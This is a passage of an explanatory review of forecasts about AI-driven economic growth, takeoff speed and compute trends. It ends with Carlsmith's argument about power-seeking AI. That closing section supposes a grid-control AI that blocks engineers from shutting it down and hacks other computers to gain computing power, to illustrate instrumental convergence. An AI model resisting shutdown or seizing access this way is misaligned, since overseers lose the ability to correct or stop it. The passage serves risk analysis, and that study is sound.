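Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who works on AI, asked a more basic question about whose output Davidson meant to measure. Gross world product counts final goods for people. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, Korinek imagined humans and AI systems living on two islands that trade with each other. The humans sell oil and buy marvellous services. The AI island's economy nearly doubles every year, while human output grows modestly because the services make up a small part of what people buy and energy keeps getting more expensive. He considered such a takeoff, with little change in ordinary statistics, one of his central scenarios. Davidson's forecast would then be wrong, although the concern behind it, that AI might transform the world, would be correct.

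Korinek also warned against treating growth curves as laws. Living things stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs, and extending that trend would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon. He suggested that economic growth over the past two centuries might look regular only because several unrelated processes happened to combine that way, and he wanted to give substantial weight to the possibility that no existing pattern would hold.

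One of Korinek's suggestions changed the argument. Davidson had written about whether labour could grow with output, and Korinek told him that the general question was whether all the inputs an economy can accumulate, taken together, show increasing returns. Davidson used this framing throughout the published report. It made his case stronger, because the argument no longer depends on whether an AI system is classed as a worker or a machine.

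### Faults in the economics and doubts about AI

None of these four economists told Davidson that he had misread the growth models. The closest objections concerned what he called knife-edge conditions, where a model gives steady growth only if some quantity takes exactly the right value. He counted steady population growth as one such condition. The second reviewer replied that the leading models do not require it and only link productivity growth to the number of researchers, however that number changes. Korinek added that any theory with predictive power imposes strict conditions, as Newton's does. Neither objection affects what happens if AI replaces workers.

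The critics' economic objections concerned things the models leave out, such as how people spend their gains and how long construction takes. Davidson's report was weak on this point. It lists regulation, raw materials, experiments and other possible brakes on a fast-growing economy, and puts less than 50% on any of them preventing 30% growth. In Coefficient Giving's edition he adds that he had "spent very little time thinking about this issue". Jones thought it was the most important issue. A generalist could learn the standard models from the literature in months, but not how much to trust them so far from the conditions they were built for, and the economists had firmer instincts about that. However, their views on the likelihood of explosive growth ranged from about zero to fairly plausible, so it is hard to say what deferring to them would have meant.

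Only Jones pressed a separate objection about the AI itself. He wrote that he did not see machine learning coming anywhere close to general cognitive ability, and thought that would take advances of a different kind. This was a judgement about computer science, on which he had no more authority than Davidson. The journalist who interviewed Jones and Korinek for Understanding AI found that people on both sides disagreed less than expected about the economic effects of human-level AI. They disagreed much more about whether such AI, including robots that could fix a toilet or mind a toddler, would arrive in the next few decades.

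### The price of an artificial worker

Erdil and Besiroglu took up the question of scale that the reviewers had raised. They asked whether growth could reach 30% even without increasing returns, simply because AI workers are cheap enough to build in large numbers. With technology held constant, their model gives growth above 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. For the cost, they used Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which comes to 3 × 10²² in a year. A dollar a year bought about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so a machine with the brain's speed cost about $15,000. An economy that saved 20% of its output would then pass the threshold, and Western countries have saved about that much in the past.

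The calculation depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to need. If the brain needed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Carlsmith's own range for the brain's computation was much wider than that. Cheaper chips would lower the cost, but the two researchers conservatively assumed that chip prices would not fall. Their result also assumes that software is as efficient as the brain and that AI workers are good substitutes for human ones, which Jones disputed.

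They also examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce land and energy, and a preference for goods made by people. They thought regulation could hold growth down, but probably only if governments coordinated worldwide and kept it up despite strong incentives to defect. They complained that many critics who cited bottlenecks never calculated how much growth a given bottleneck would allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, higher than Davidson did, but warned against putting much confidence in the number. Open Philanthropy funded the work and Davidson commented on it, so it is not an independent check on his conclusions.

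In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond called both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. He pointed out that rich economies already struggle to sustain 3% growth, and that a breakthrough such as curing cancer can happen only once.

### Looking for signs in the data

The climate economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests of whether the American economy was heading for explosive growth, using measures such as wages, productivity and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. On data up to 2014, five tests gave no sign of it and two suggested that it might come around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt an explosion before 2040, though not one later in the century. He also corrected the long-run curves, which overstated today's growth, by starting them from the actual rate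 of the past 20 years, about 3.5%. This delayed the projected explosion by about 40 years.

World output has still grown by only about 3% a year since the rebound from the pandemic. This is consistent with the views of both Davidson and his critics, since his scenario starts only when AI can replace most workers. Korinek and Patrick McKelvey have meanwhile estimated the output of the AI economy separately, counting the computation behind it and adjusting for quality. Their headline estimates of its growth range from 2,000% to 2,600%. According to *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a commentary on their paper, these figures describe what AI systems have the capacity to produce and are of little use for judging ordinary output or human welfare. Davidson defines explosive growth in terms of gross world product alone, so none of this growth counts as explosive until it appears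 in the national accounts.

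## The model of takeoff speed and its reviewers

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, measures the AI transition mainly by what AI can do, because an AI boom may show up in national accounts only long after the systems behind it have become powerful. The report estimates the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that employers would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. The report weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020, so the 20% milestone corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of $100 trillion. Davidson thought the AI of the time could automate less than 1% of tasks.

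He called the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. At 5%, a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for the whole figure, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. A short takeoff would leave governments little time to react to early warnings and researchers little time to test safety methods on systems that resemble the dangerous ones.

### Distance divided by speed

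Davidson built on Cotra's framework, but instead of letting better algorithms lower the training requirement, he counted each improvement, which he called software, as extra compute. One FLOP used with the software of 2025 might be worth ten used with the software of 2020. The total is effective compute:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Because the three quantities multiply, their growth rates add up. Their combined growth has to cover the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess, based on evidence he called weak, was a gap of four orders of magnitude, from 10³² to 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

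| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of existing AI | AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP, and 10²⁷ would be too little for 20% of tasks | Below 9 |
| Growth of language models | GPT-3 took about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and two more jumps of that size might cross the gap | About 5 |
| Brain size and IQ | A brain 10% bigger goes with about 5 more IQ points, so one ten times bigger might add 120 | About 2 |
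| Horizon length | Training on 10-second tasks might be enough for 20%, while the rest might need month-long tasks | Above 5 |
| Trouble automating part of a job | Employers may be unable to use AI until it can do nearly the whole job | Smaller |

Davidson described the IQ calculation as "extrapolating heroically". It extends a pattern among people, whose brains differ modestly in size, to a brain ten times larger.

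He first estimated the speed without any help from AI itself. Once investors recognized how much AI could earn, he expected world spending on computation to double every three years, FLOP per dollar to double about as fast at first, and software to double every 2.2 years. Together these slightly more than double effective compute each year, an increase of about a third of an order of magnitude. He expected hardware progress to speed up later, and put the combined rate at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Developers could also devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run, which would quickly add one order of magnitude, but only once. The other three would take about eight years at 0.4 a year, so the average speed over the whole gap of four orders of magnitude is 0.5 a year.

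### The loop

His Full Takeoff Model is a computer simulation in which AI contributes to its own development. At each step, the simulation calculates the size of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks AI can automate. Automation raises the output of hardware and software research and of the whole economy. Better chips, better algorithms and more money then make the next run larger.

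Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. Workers concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of it, and AI keeps pace on its own half, so output doubles. AI can then do far more of its tasks than people did. Under the assumption about bottlenecks that Davidson had defended against Benjamin Jones, this raises output at most another fourfold, or eightfold in all. By a rough calculation, Jones's figures would cap the total at about threefold. Davidson applied the same reasoning to research.

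With Davidson's best guesses and no automation, the simulation took about 12 years to cross the gap, longer than the simple calculation because it included more bottlenecks. Automation cut that to about five years. He then ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the median fell to about three years. It fell partly because he ruled out contradictory combinations of inputs, such as AGI that is easy to train but has a huge gap before it, and partly because AI research might be easier to automate than other work.

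Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12.5 years in another tenth (a different passage gives 11). Davidson adjusted these results by eye for sudden breakthroughs and slow deployment, giving his own 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of 0.3, 3 and 20 years. He also guessed that superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task, would follow AGI in less than a year.

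The model's median year for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives with the same training requirements. About six of those years came from AI speeding up research and growth, and about two from faster growth in spending.

Davidson credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas. Programmers at Epoch AI built the simulation and an online version in which readers can enter their own values. Davidson also thanked Korinek and another economist, Jakub Growiec, for feedback.

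### Errors a careful reader could find

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, in Open Philanthropy's folder for the report, contains comments from a reader who follows machine-learning research very closely. The reader called the report close to the best this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity.

The reviewer's most serious complaint concerned the effective FLOP gap, probably the model's most important input. The gap runs from the useful task that is easiest for AI to the one that is hardest. Davidson had based his estimate partly on how quickly AI improves within one domain, such as Go, which the reviewer considered a category error. AI had passed through the whole range of human skill at Go before it could begin many other kinds of work. That range may overstate the gap, because only the best players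 earn a living from the game, or understate it, because it leaves out the differences between Go and other tasks.

Davidson had also averaged estimates that were lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two orders of magnitude and another shows at least four, the gap is at least four, and averaging them to three is a mistake. On this reasoning, the gap was probably larger than Davidson thought, and takeoff slower. An author with Davidson's training might have been expected to catch such an elementary error in logic.

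A third objection, which took specialist knowledge to make, was that the model multiplies software by hardware, as if a better algorithm were worth the same factor at every scale. Transformers, the design behind current language models, gain more from extra compute than LSTMs, an older design. The reviewer calculated that for a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁴, switching from LSTMs to transformers would be worth about 150 times more than the model assumes. Three such changes would be worth several million times more, and AGI would come much sooner.

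The reviewer also asked Davidson to test the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI, or at least to list surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. Passing the 2012 test would not have proved much, because Davidson had probably chosen some inputs with the past record in mind, but failing it would have been informative. The reviewer thought that if the model was roughly right, takeoff would probably be slower than it predicted, but that some new trick might take AI "over the finish line" within a few years, which the model could not represent.

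Another critic found a fault by reading the program's code. Suppose a forecaster raises the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10³². AI investment should not take off any earlier, but in the model it takes off about two and a half years earlier. This happens because the code spaces the thresholds in fixed proportion to the gap, the ratio between those two requirements. It sets the threshold for 5% of tasks at the full requirement divided by the gap raised to the power 9.5/7. Increasing the gap from 10⁴ to 10⁷ therefore lowers that threshold from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP, a more than tenfold drop.

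Davidson's defence was that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too. That is a reasonable guess, but few users of the online version would have known they were making it. The same critic disputed Davidson's conclusion that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI. Davidson had recommended this conclusion even to people who reject his framework. It holds when a user changes only the gap. When the critic also made human work harder to replace, as one might expect if automation were proving difficult, a slower takeoff came with later AGI.

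### Five reasons for a later date

A longer review, which Davidson encouraged its author to publish, accepted the loop but argued that it would run more slowly. First, it argued that training data could get worse as machine-written text fills the internet and copyright holders withdraw their work. Second, it argued that the models of the time could not reason abstractly, so more compute alone would not make them reliable enough for hospitals or banks. As evidence it cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program had scored 31% by November 2023, against 84% for people. This evidence is now out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the test's first version.

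The third argument was that automation would raise output less than Davidson assumed, because displaced workers do not all find equally productive jobs and companies will adopt AI that is merely cheaper than people. Davidson agreed that his assumptions about output were "aggressive and unrealistic", but doubted that this changed much, since the share of output invested in AI matters more than total output. The fifth was that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, would set hardware back by about 20 months.

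The fourth objection was that the model understates how much researchers duplicate one another's efforts when more of them work on a problem at once. Davidson raised research effort to the power 0.7, so doubling the researchers multiplies progress by about 1.6. The critic cited estimates of this exponent for machine learning of between 0.02 and 0.13. Lowering it to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045 under the model's standard settings, although another reader found a delay of only two or three years with his own settings. Davidson answered that part of the measured penalty for adding researchers reflects higher salaries and weaker recruits as a field expands, and that neither applies to copies of an AI. He added that if crowding reduces progress that much, running fewer copies at higher speed becomes more valuable, which would make the jump in progress at AGI larger.

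### Whether AI research can speed itself up

At Forethought, Davidson studied one part of the loop, asking whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all the research on AI software and nobody built more chips. Better software lets the same chips do the work of more AI researchers. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. As in the growth models, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below. The 2023 model used an r of about 1.25, based on data that Davidson described as shaky.

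In 2025 Davidson published a paper with Daniel Eth arguing that such a "software intelligence explosion" was possible, and another with Thomas Houlden on how large it would be. The second paper estimated r, how far software could improve before reaching physical limits, and the initial boost from automation. Davidson thought r might already be below 1, in which case the explosion could deliver less than three years' worth of ordinary progress. When a reader objected that the paper had far more mathematical detail than the evidence could support, he replied that the model made the reasoning transparent, but warned that the distance to the limits was "a massive remaining uncertainty".

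He then wrote a more general treatment with academic economists, including Korinek. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) added a second feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it cannot show how close AI research is to that point.

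Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether improvements in AI already raise research productivity enough for progress to accelerate with no growth in human staff or compute. They measured AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On past trends, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute, and they estimated that 15% more research effort yields about 15% better algorithms. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of this gain since the launch of coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves, was about 9%. They concluded that the loop is too weak at present but appears to be getting stronger.

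Most of the evidence on research productivity comes from the companies, and it is poor.

| Measure | Reported figure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain, METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | People estimated it themselves |
| Productivity gain, Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model | About 4 times | Self-reported by staff of the company selling the model |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | Counts lines of code, which may add little to research |
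| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent running coding models, over six months | 100 times | Measures use, from an unknown starting level |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart, another measure of use, showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Cunningham and colleagues thought the survey figures showed a clear upward trend, but found their size hard to interpret. None of these figures isolates what an extra point of capability adds. For scale, a fourfold gain spread over 15 points of the index would be about 9% a point, and a twofold gain under 5%. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's account of AI building AI, along with sincere belief.

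The 15% threshold is also sensitive to its inputs. The economists assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. One estimate they list is ten times, which in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they measured. A figure of 2.5 times gives a threshold of about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. METR (2026), where two of the economists work, called the calibration "very loose" and said that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

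Others expect friction to prevent runaway self-improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as a company puts more agents and compute into a problem, more of the agents' work is repetition, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model to reach a condition similar to the economists', and finds that rising research difficulty can end self-amplification after it has begun.

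An acceleration could also stay confined to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow ability to improve algorithms, where a computer can easily check the result, from the broad abilities that the rest of the economy pays for. Some algorithms will also reach a limit, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. If the feedback loop relied only on narrow abilities, AI research might speed up greatly while AI still lacked the data to learn many other tasks. Davidson's model allows research to be easier to automate than other work, but it has no separate input for data and assumes that enough effective compute will eventually let AI perform every cognitive task.

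## The compute forecasts checked against later measurements

Cotra and Davidson both had to assume how fast effective compute would grow. The dates their models gave are still in the future, but researchers have since measured most of the components of that growth. In February 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten reported that the two analysts had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6 times a year, while it had actually grown about 10.7 times a year. He attributed most of the gap to algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson had expected to improve by about 30% a year, compared with a measured rate of about 200%.

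Alexander's comparison drew on the work of an analyst who reran Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. That analyst's figures differed from Alexander's: 2.5 times a year in the model and 12 times a year in reality.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and the cost of training runs grows 3.5 times a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites earlier Epoch estimates of about 1.3 times a year for chips and 3 times a year for algorithms.

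| Input | Cotra (2020) | Davidson's online model (2023) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, then 1.4 times a year | 1.9 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3 times a year | Slow growth | 1.3 to 1.5 times a year |
| Length of training runs | Not modelled | Not modelled | Increasing, with no agreed rate |
| Algorithms | 1.2 to 1.4 times a year | About 1.25 times a year | About 3 times a year, much disputed |
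| Effective compute | 2.3 to 2.6 times a year after 2025 | About 2.5 times a year | 11 to 15 times a year |

Epoch lists longer training runs as one of three sources of growth, along with more chips and better chips. If spending means the cost of a run, it already accounts for run length, since a longer run costs more. Alexander counted spending as money for chips and data centres, so he needed a separate factor for run length.

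Cotra's forecast of physical compute for 2025 was close. Her figures implied that the richest developer could afford a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP that year, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. The match was partly luck. She had set the price of computation too high, as she realised in 2022, but she probably also overestimated spending, at $1 billion, which would have offset the first error. Epoch estimated that training GPT-4.5, another very large model, cost about $400 million.

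### Why the two comparisons differ

The analyst of 2025 multiplied growth in training compute, which Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put at four to five times a year in 2024, by a threefold gain in algorithms to get about 12. Alexander multiplied separate trends for spending, price and run length to get 3.6 for physical compute, then multiplied by three for algorithms to get 10.7. (His figure for the total growth the forecasters expected is also 3.6, by coincidence.) Epoch's trends were not very consistent at the time, since spending growth of 2.6 times a year and price gains of 1.35 imply compute growth of 3.5, well short of the 4.6 that Epoch measured directly. The newer figures are consistent, since spending growth of 3.5 and price gains of 1.49 imply 5.2. Fivefold growth in compute and threefold gains in algorithms would put the true total nearer 15 than 10.7.

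The forecast of 2.5 comes from the starting settings of Davidson's online model. Dividing Alexander's 3.6 by his 1.3 for algorithms leaves about 2.8 for physical compute, which is higher than Davidson's figure. The difference may arise because Cotra expected spending to rise steeply until 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so the average rate depends on the years it covers.

Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude, using Alexander's figures and a little over half using the other analyst's. They are the largest single source of error in both cases.

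### What faster growth does to the date

Alexander described the distance to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a growth factor of g a year, crossing it takes

12 ÷ log₁₀(g) years

which is about 22 years at 3.6 and about 12 years at 10.7. Starting from 2020, that is the difference between 2042 and 2032. Correcting only the algorithms gives about 13 years, while correcting only the physical compute gives about 18. This supports Alexander's claim that fixing the one parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations.

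But this simple division leaves out the ceilings in Cotra's model. She let better algorithms cut the medium-horizon requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most, and algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that ceiling by 2026. The table gives rough recalculations of the medium-horizon example, all starting from her values for 2025.

| Change to the medium-horizon example | Year |
|---|---|
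| None | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, ceiling kept | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year, ceiling removed | 2032 |
| Measured rates for algorithms, spending and price, ceilings kept | 2038 |
| Measured rates, ceiling on algorithms removed | 2030 |

Faster algorithmic progress alone doesn't change the forecast date, because the compute requirement reaches its floor early and the date then depends on when budgets grow enough to meet it. A date of 2032 would require algorithms to improve more than 100,000-fold in twelve years, more than Cotra allowed for any anchor. The forecast therefore needed both a faster rate of progress and a higher limit on total progress. Only the rate has been measured, and the limit is unknown.

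Cotra's error in the rate of algorithmic progress came mainly from relying on a study of an easy task, and less from her decision to slow the rate down. The 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown had measured is equivalent to growth of about 1.7 times a year. Using it unchanged would have closed only about a third of the gap to threefold growth. Alexander notes that later research found the measured speed of algorithmic progress varied by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks.

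The choice of anchors affected the model's estimates less than critics expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the neural network anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the estimates.

### Davidson's model, run again

In 2025, an analyst put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Alexander credits Epoch's numbers with bringing the date to 2030, but the rest of that shift came from also changing the amount of effective compute that full automation is assumed to require.

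Davidson put the compute needed for full automation at 10³⁶ FLOP. The analyst instead estimated it from existing systems, assuming that models of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Those models represented about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson assumed a gap of six orders of magnitude between AI that can automate 1% of tasks and AI that can automate all of them. With that gap, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times less than his estimate. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. The published figure of 2030 is an average over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035, and the central and conservative scenarios include a slowdown in the growth of compute and algorithms.

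The 2.5% is a judgement, which the analyst supported with METR's tests. In these, late-2024 models did as well on machine-learning engineering tasks as human researchers given about four hours. Success on selected tasks with clear scores doesn't translate directly into a share of a researcher's job, and the analyst conceded that a figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the dates substantially. The analyst also made a rough check based on pay. If AI could do 1% of the work, a company might pay about $500 a month per researcher for it, and the analyst thought companies would probably pay more.

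Even the first change involved some tuning. Davidson's model derives software progress from growth in research effort, so the analyst set that effort to grow 2.4 times a year, the value that produces a threefold gain. For a reader who accepts Epoch's measurements but not the 2.5%, the relevant result is 2034.

### Forecasters on the same inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions. Three questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each. Hadshar compared the answers with Cotra's in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

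| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | About $400 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for spending to double | 2 years | 8.4 years | About 7 months |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Time for algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 8 months |

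Cotra was closer than the superforecasters on spending and price, although she had made most of her forecasts two years earlier. Many of the superforecasters estimated current costs and multiplied them by a modest factor. Some used outdated prices, so they unknowingly predicted that computation would become more expensive. Cotra had asked what a company with a strong reason to build a transformative model could afford to spend. By 2023, according to Epoch's estimates, the most expensive run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for the end of 2024.

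The superforecasters came closer on algorithmic progress, but their question was easier because it covered only image classification, where Cotra had also expected faster progress. Hadshar applied a rough version of Cotra's adjustment to the superforecasters' answers and found that it hardly changed the model's results.

With the superforecasters' median inputs, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance that someone can afford the compute for transformative AI by 2050, compared with 46% on her own inputs. The median date moves to about 2090. When asked directly, the superforecasters put the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year, at 3.75%, while their inputs imply about 35%. Most of them evidently rejected the model's premise that affordable compute leads to transformative AI, so better measurements of compute would not have changed their minds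 much.

Superforecasters also underestimated what AI would be able to do. On four AI questions, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while experts in the field gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Three of the questions were about benchmark scores, and one was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across the tournament's 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a program that extended the current trend.

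### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate that both reruns rely on is the least certain of the measurements. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then needed to separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithms. For this they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. These families show how much capability extra compute buys, and the researchers credited the remaining improvement at the frontier to algorithms:

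yearly fall in compute needed = exp(Δb ÷ k)

Here k is the gain in capability when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), and Δb is the yearly gain that compute does not explain. With k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, algorithms improve about sixfold a year. Estimated separately, the yearly improvement is fivefold for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and 20-fold for the third. The researchers could not identify why the third estimate was so much higher. Across all three families, the range runs from one, which means no progress, to 50.

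Other estimates of algorithmic progress differ because they measure different things. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's estimate of two to six times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers how quickly the compute needed falls for matching an existing level of capability, which is easier than reaching a new one. A reader of the LessWrong copy thought 60 times a year was too high for this but three times was too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, in which case "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for it.

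*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) raised a problem for the forecasting models. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. These improvements and other inventions from the literature accounted for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale. The biggest gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, and it grew with the size of the run. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a higher one.

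If much of the measured progress depends on scale in this way, it would slow when developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs. One of Davidson's reviewers had raised this point, but the corrected forecasts still multiplied algorithms and compute as separate factors. The faster rate may therefore be right for the years since 2020 but a poor guide to a period of flat budgets. The finding also helps explain why AlexNet misled Cotra, since matching a 2012 image classifier takes very little compute by modern standards.

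### What the growth rates cannot confirm

Alexander wrote that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". The superforecasters of 2022 would have thought even the 2050s too early. According to Hadshar, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that changes the world about as profoundly. Their forecast is weak evidence against him, because it is four years old and the Forecasting Research Institute later found that the same group had underestimated AI progress. Epoch's 2023 model estimates the training requirement from scaling laws instead of from brains. When it extends past trends, it gives a median of 2036 for transformative AI, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*.

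Faster growth in compute gives anyone who accepts Cotra's training requirements a strong reason to expect earlier dates, but it matters little to someone who doubts that compute is what is missing. Nobody has measured how much compute transformative AI requires, though later measurements allow a weak test of the lowest anchors. At a rate of three times a year, algorithms improved about 240-fold between 2020 and 2025, which makes the Grok 4 run equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median of the lifetime anchor, and transformative AI has not arrived. At the same growth rates, the largest runs would pass the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP in about 2027.

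However, the result depends heavily on how fast algorithms improved. If they improved sixfold a year, the run was equivalent to about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP and had nearly reached the short-horizon median. At 50-fold a year, the top of the range that Ho and colleagues found, it would have passed the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴, which Cotra thought most likely. Either algorithms have improved much more slowly than that, or a transformative model needs more compute than her central estimate.

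## The argument of the power-seeking report

The compute forecasts don't address what a transformative AI system would do once built. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the possibility that AI systems would gain power over people, that people would be unable to take it back, and that this would ruin humanity's future. Writers had given similar warnings for years, but they did not all mean the same thing. Carlsmith set out the argument as six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

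Apart from that one multiplication, the report contains almost no mathematics and no original data. Carlsmith spends much of it defining the terms in the premises.

### Which AI systems the argument is about

Carlsmith restricted the argument to systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he called APS systems. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. Such a system could predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could.

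AlphaGo counts as a planner, but its model covers only the Go board, so it lacks strategic awareness. A language model that writes a business plan because it has learned to predict text is not a planner in Carlsmith's sense, unless it chooses its words to bring about some outcome. Several simple programs working together can count as one APS system. If one program proposes company strategies, another predicts their profits and a third checks whether they are legal, the combination plans even though no part does so alone.

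The argument depends on all three properties. A weak system that seeks power does little harm, a system without plans has no use for power, and one without strategic awareness cannot recognise that power would help. Carlsmith deliberately avoided the terms "superintelligence" and "AGI". He also did not assume that an AI maximises a mathematical utility function, an assumption critics had attacked in earlier versions of the argument. He set a low threshold for capability and warned that some APS systems might not be threatening at all.

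### Why power helps with almost any goal

One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. That could do serious harm, but engineers can notice the fault and fix it. Now suppose the system also plans ahead and its model of the world includes the engineers. It can no longer supply the favoured town if they switch it off, and it could route electricity better with more computing power. A plan that includes blocking the engineers or hacking into other computers may then score higher by the system's own objectives than one that does not.

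The example would work as well with almost any other goal. Carlsmith called this instrumental convergence, following earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's list of things that help with most goals includes staying in operation, keeping the same goals, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. Power gives an agent more options, which makes it more likely that one of them leads to an outcome it prefers.

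Carlsmith treated the link between faulty objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could turn out false. An APS system might have faulty objectives and still never consider seizing power, perhaps because training had removed that way of thinking. He suspected this would be hard to achieve, since the system would have to understand what power could do for it yet always overlook this.

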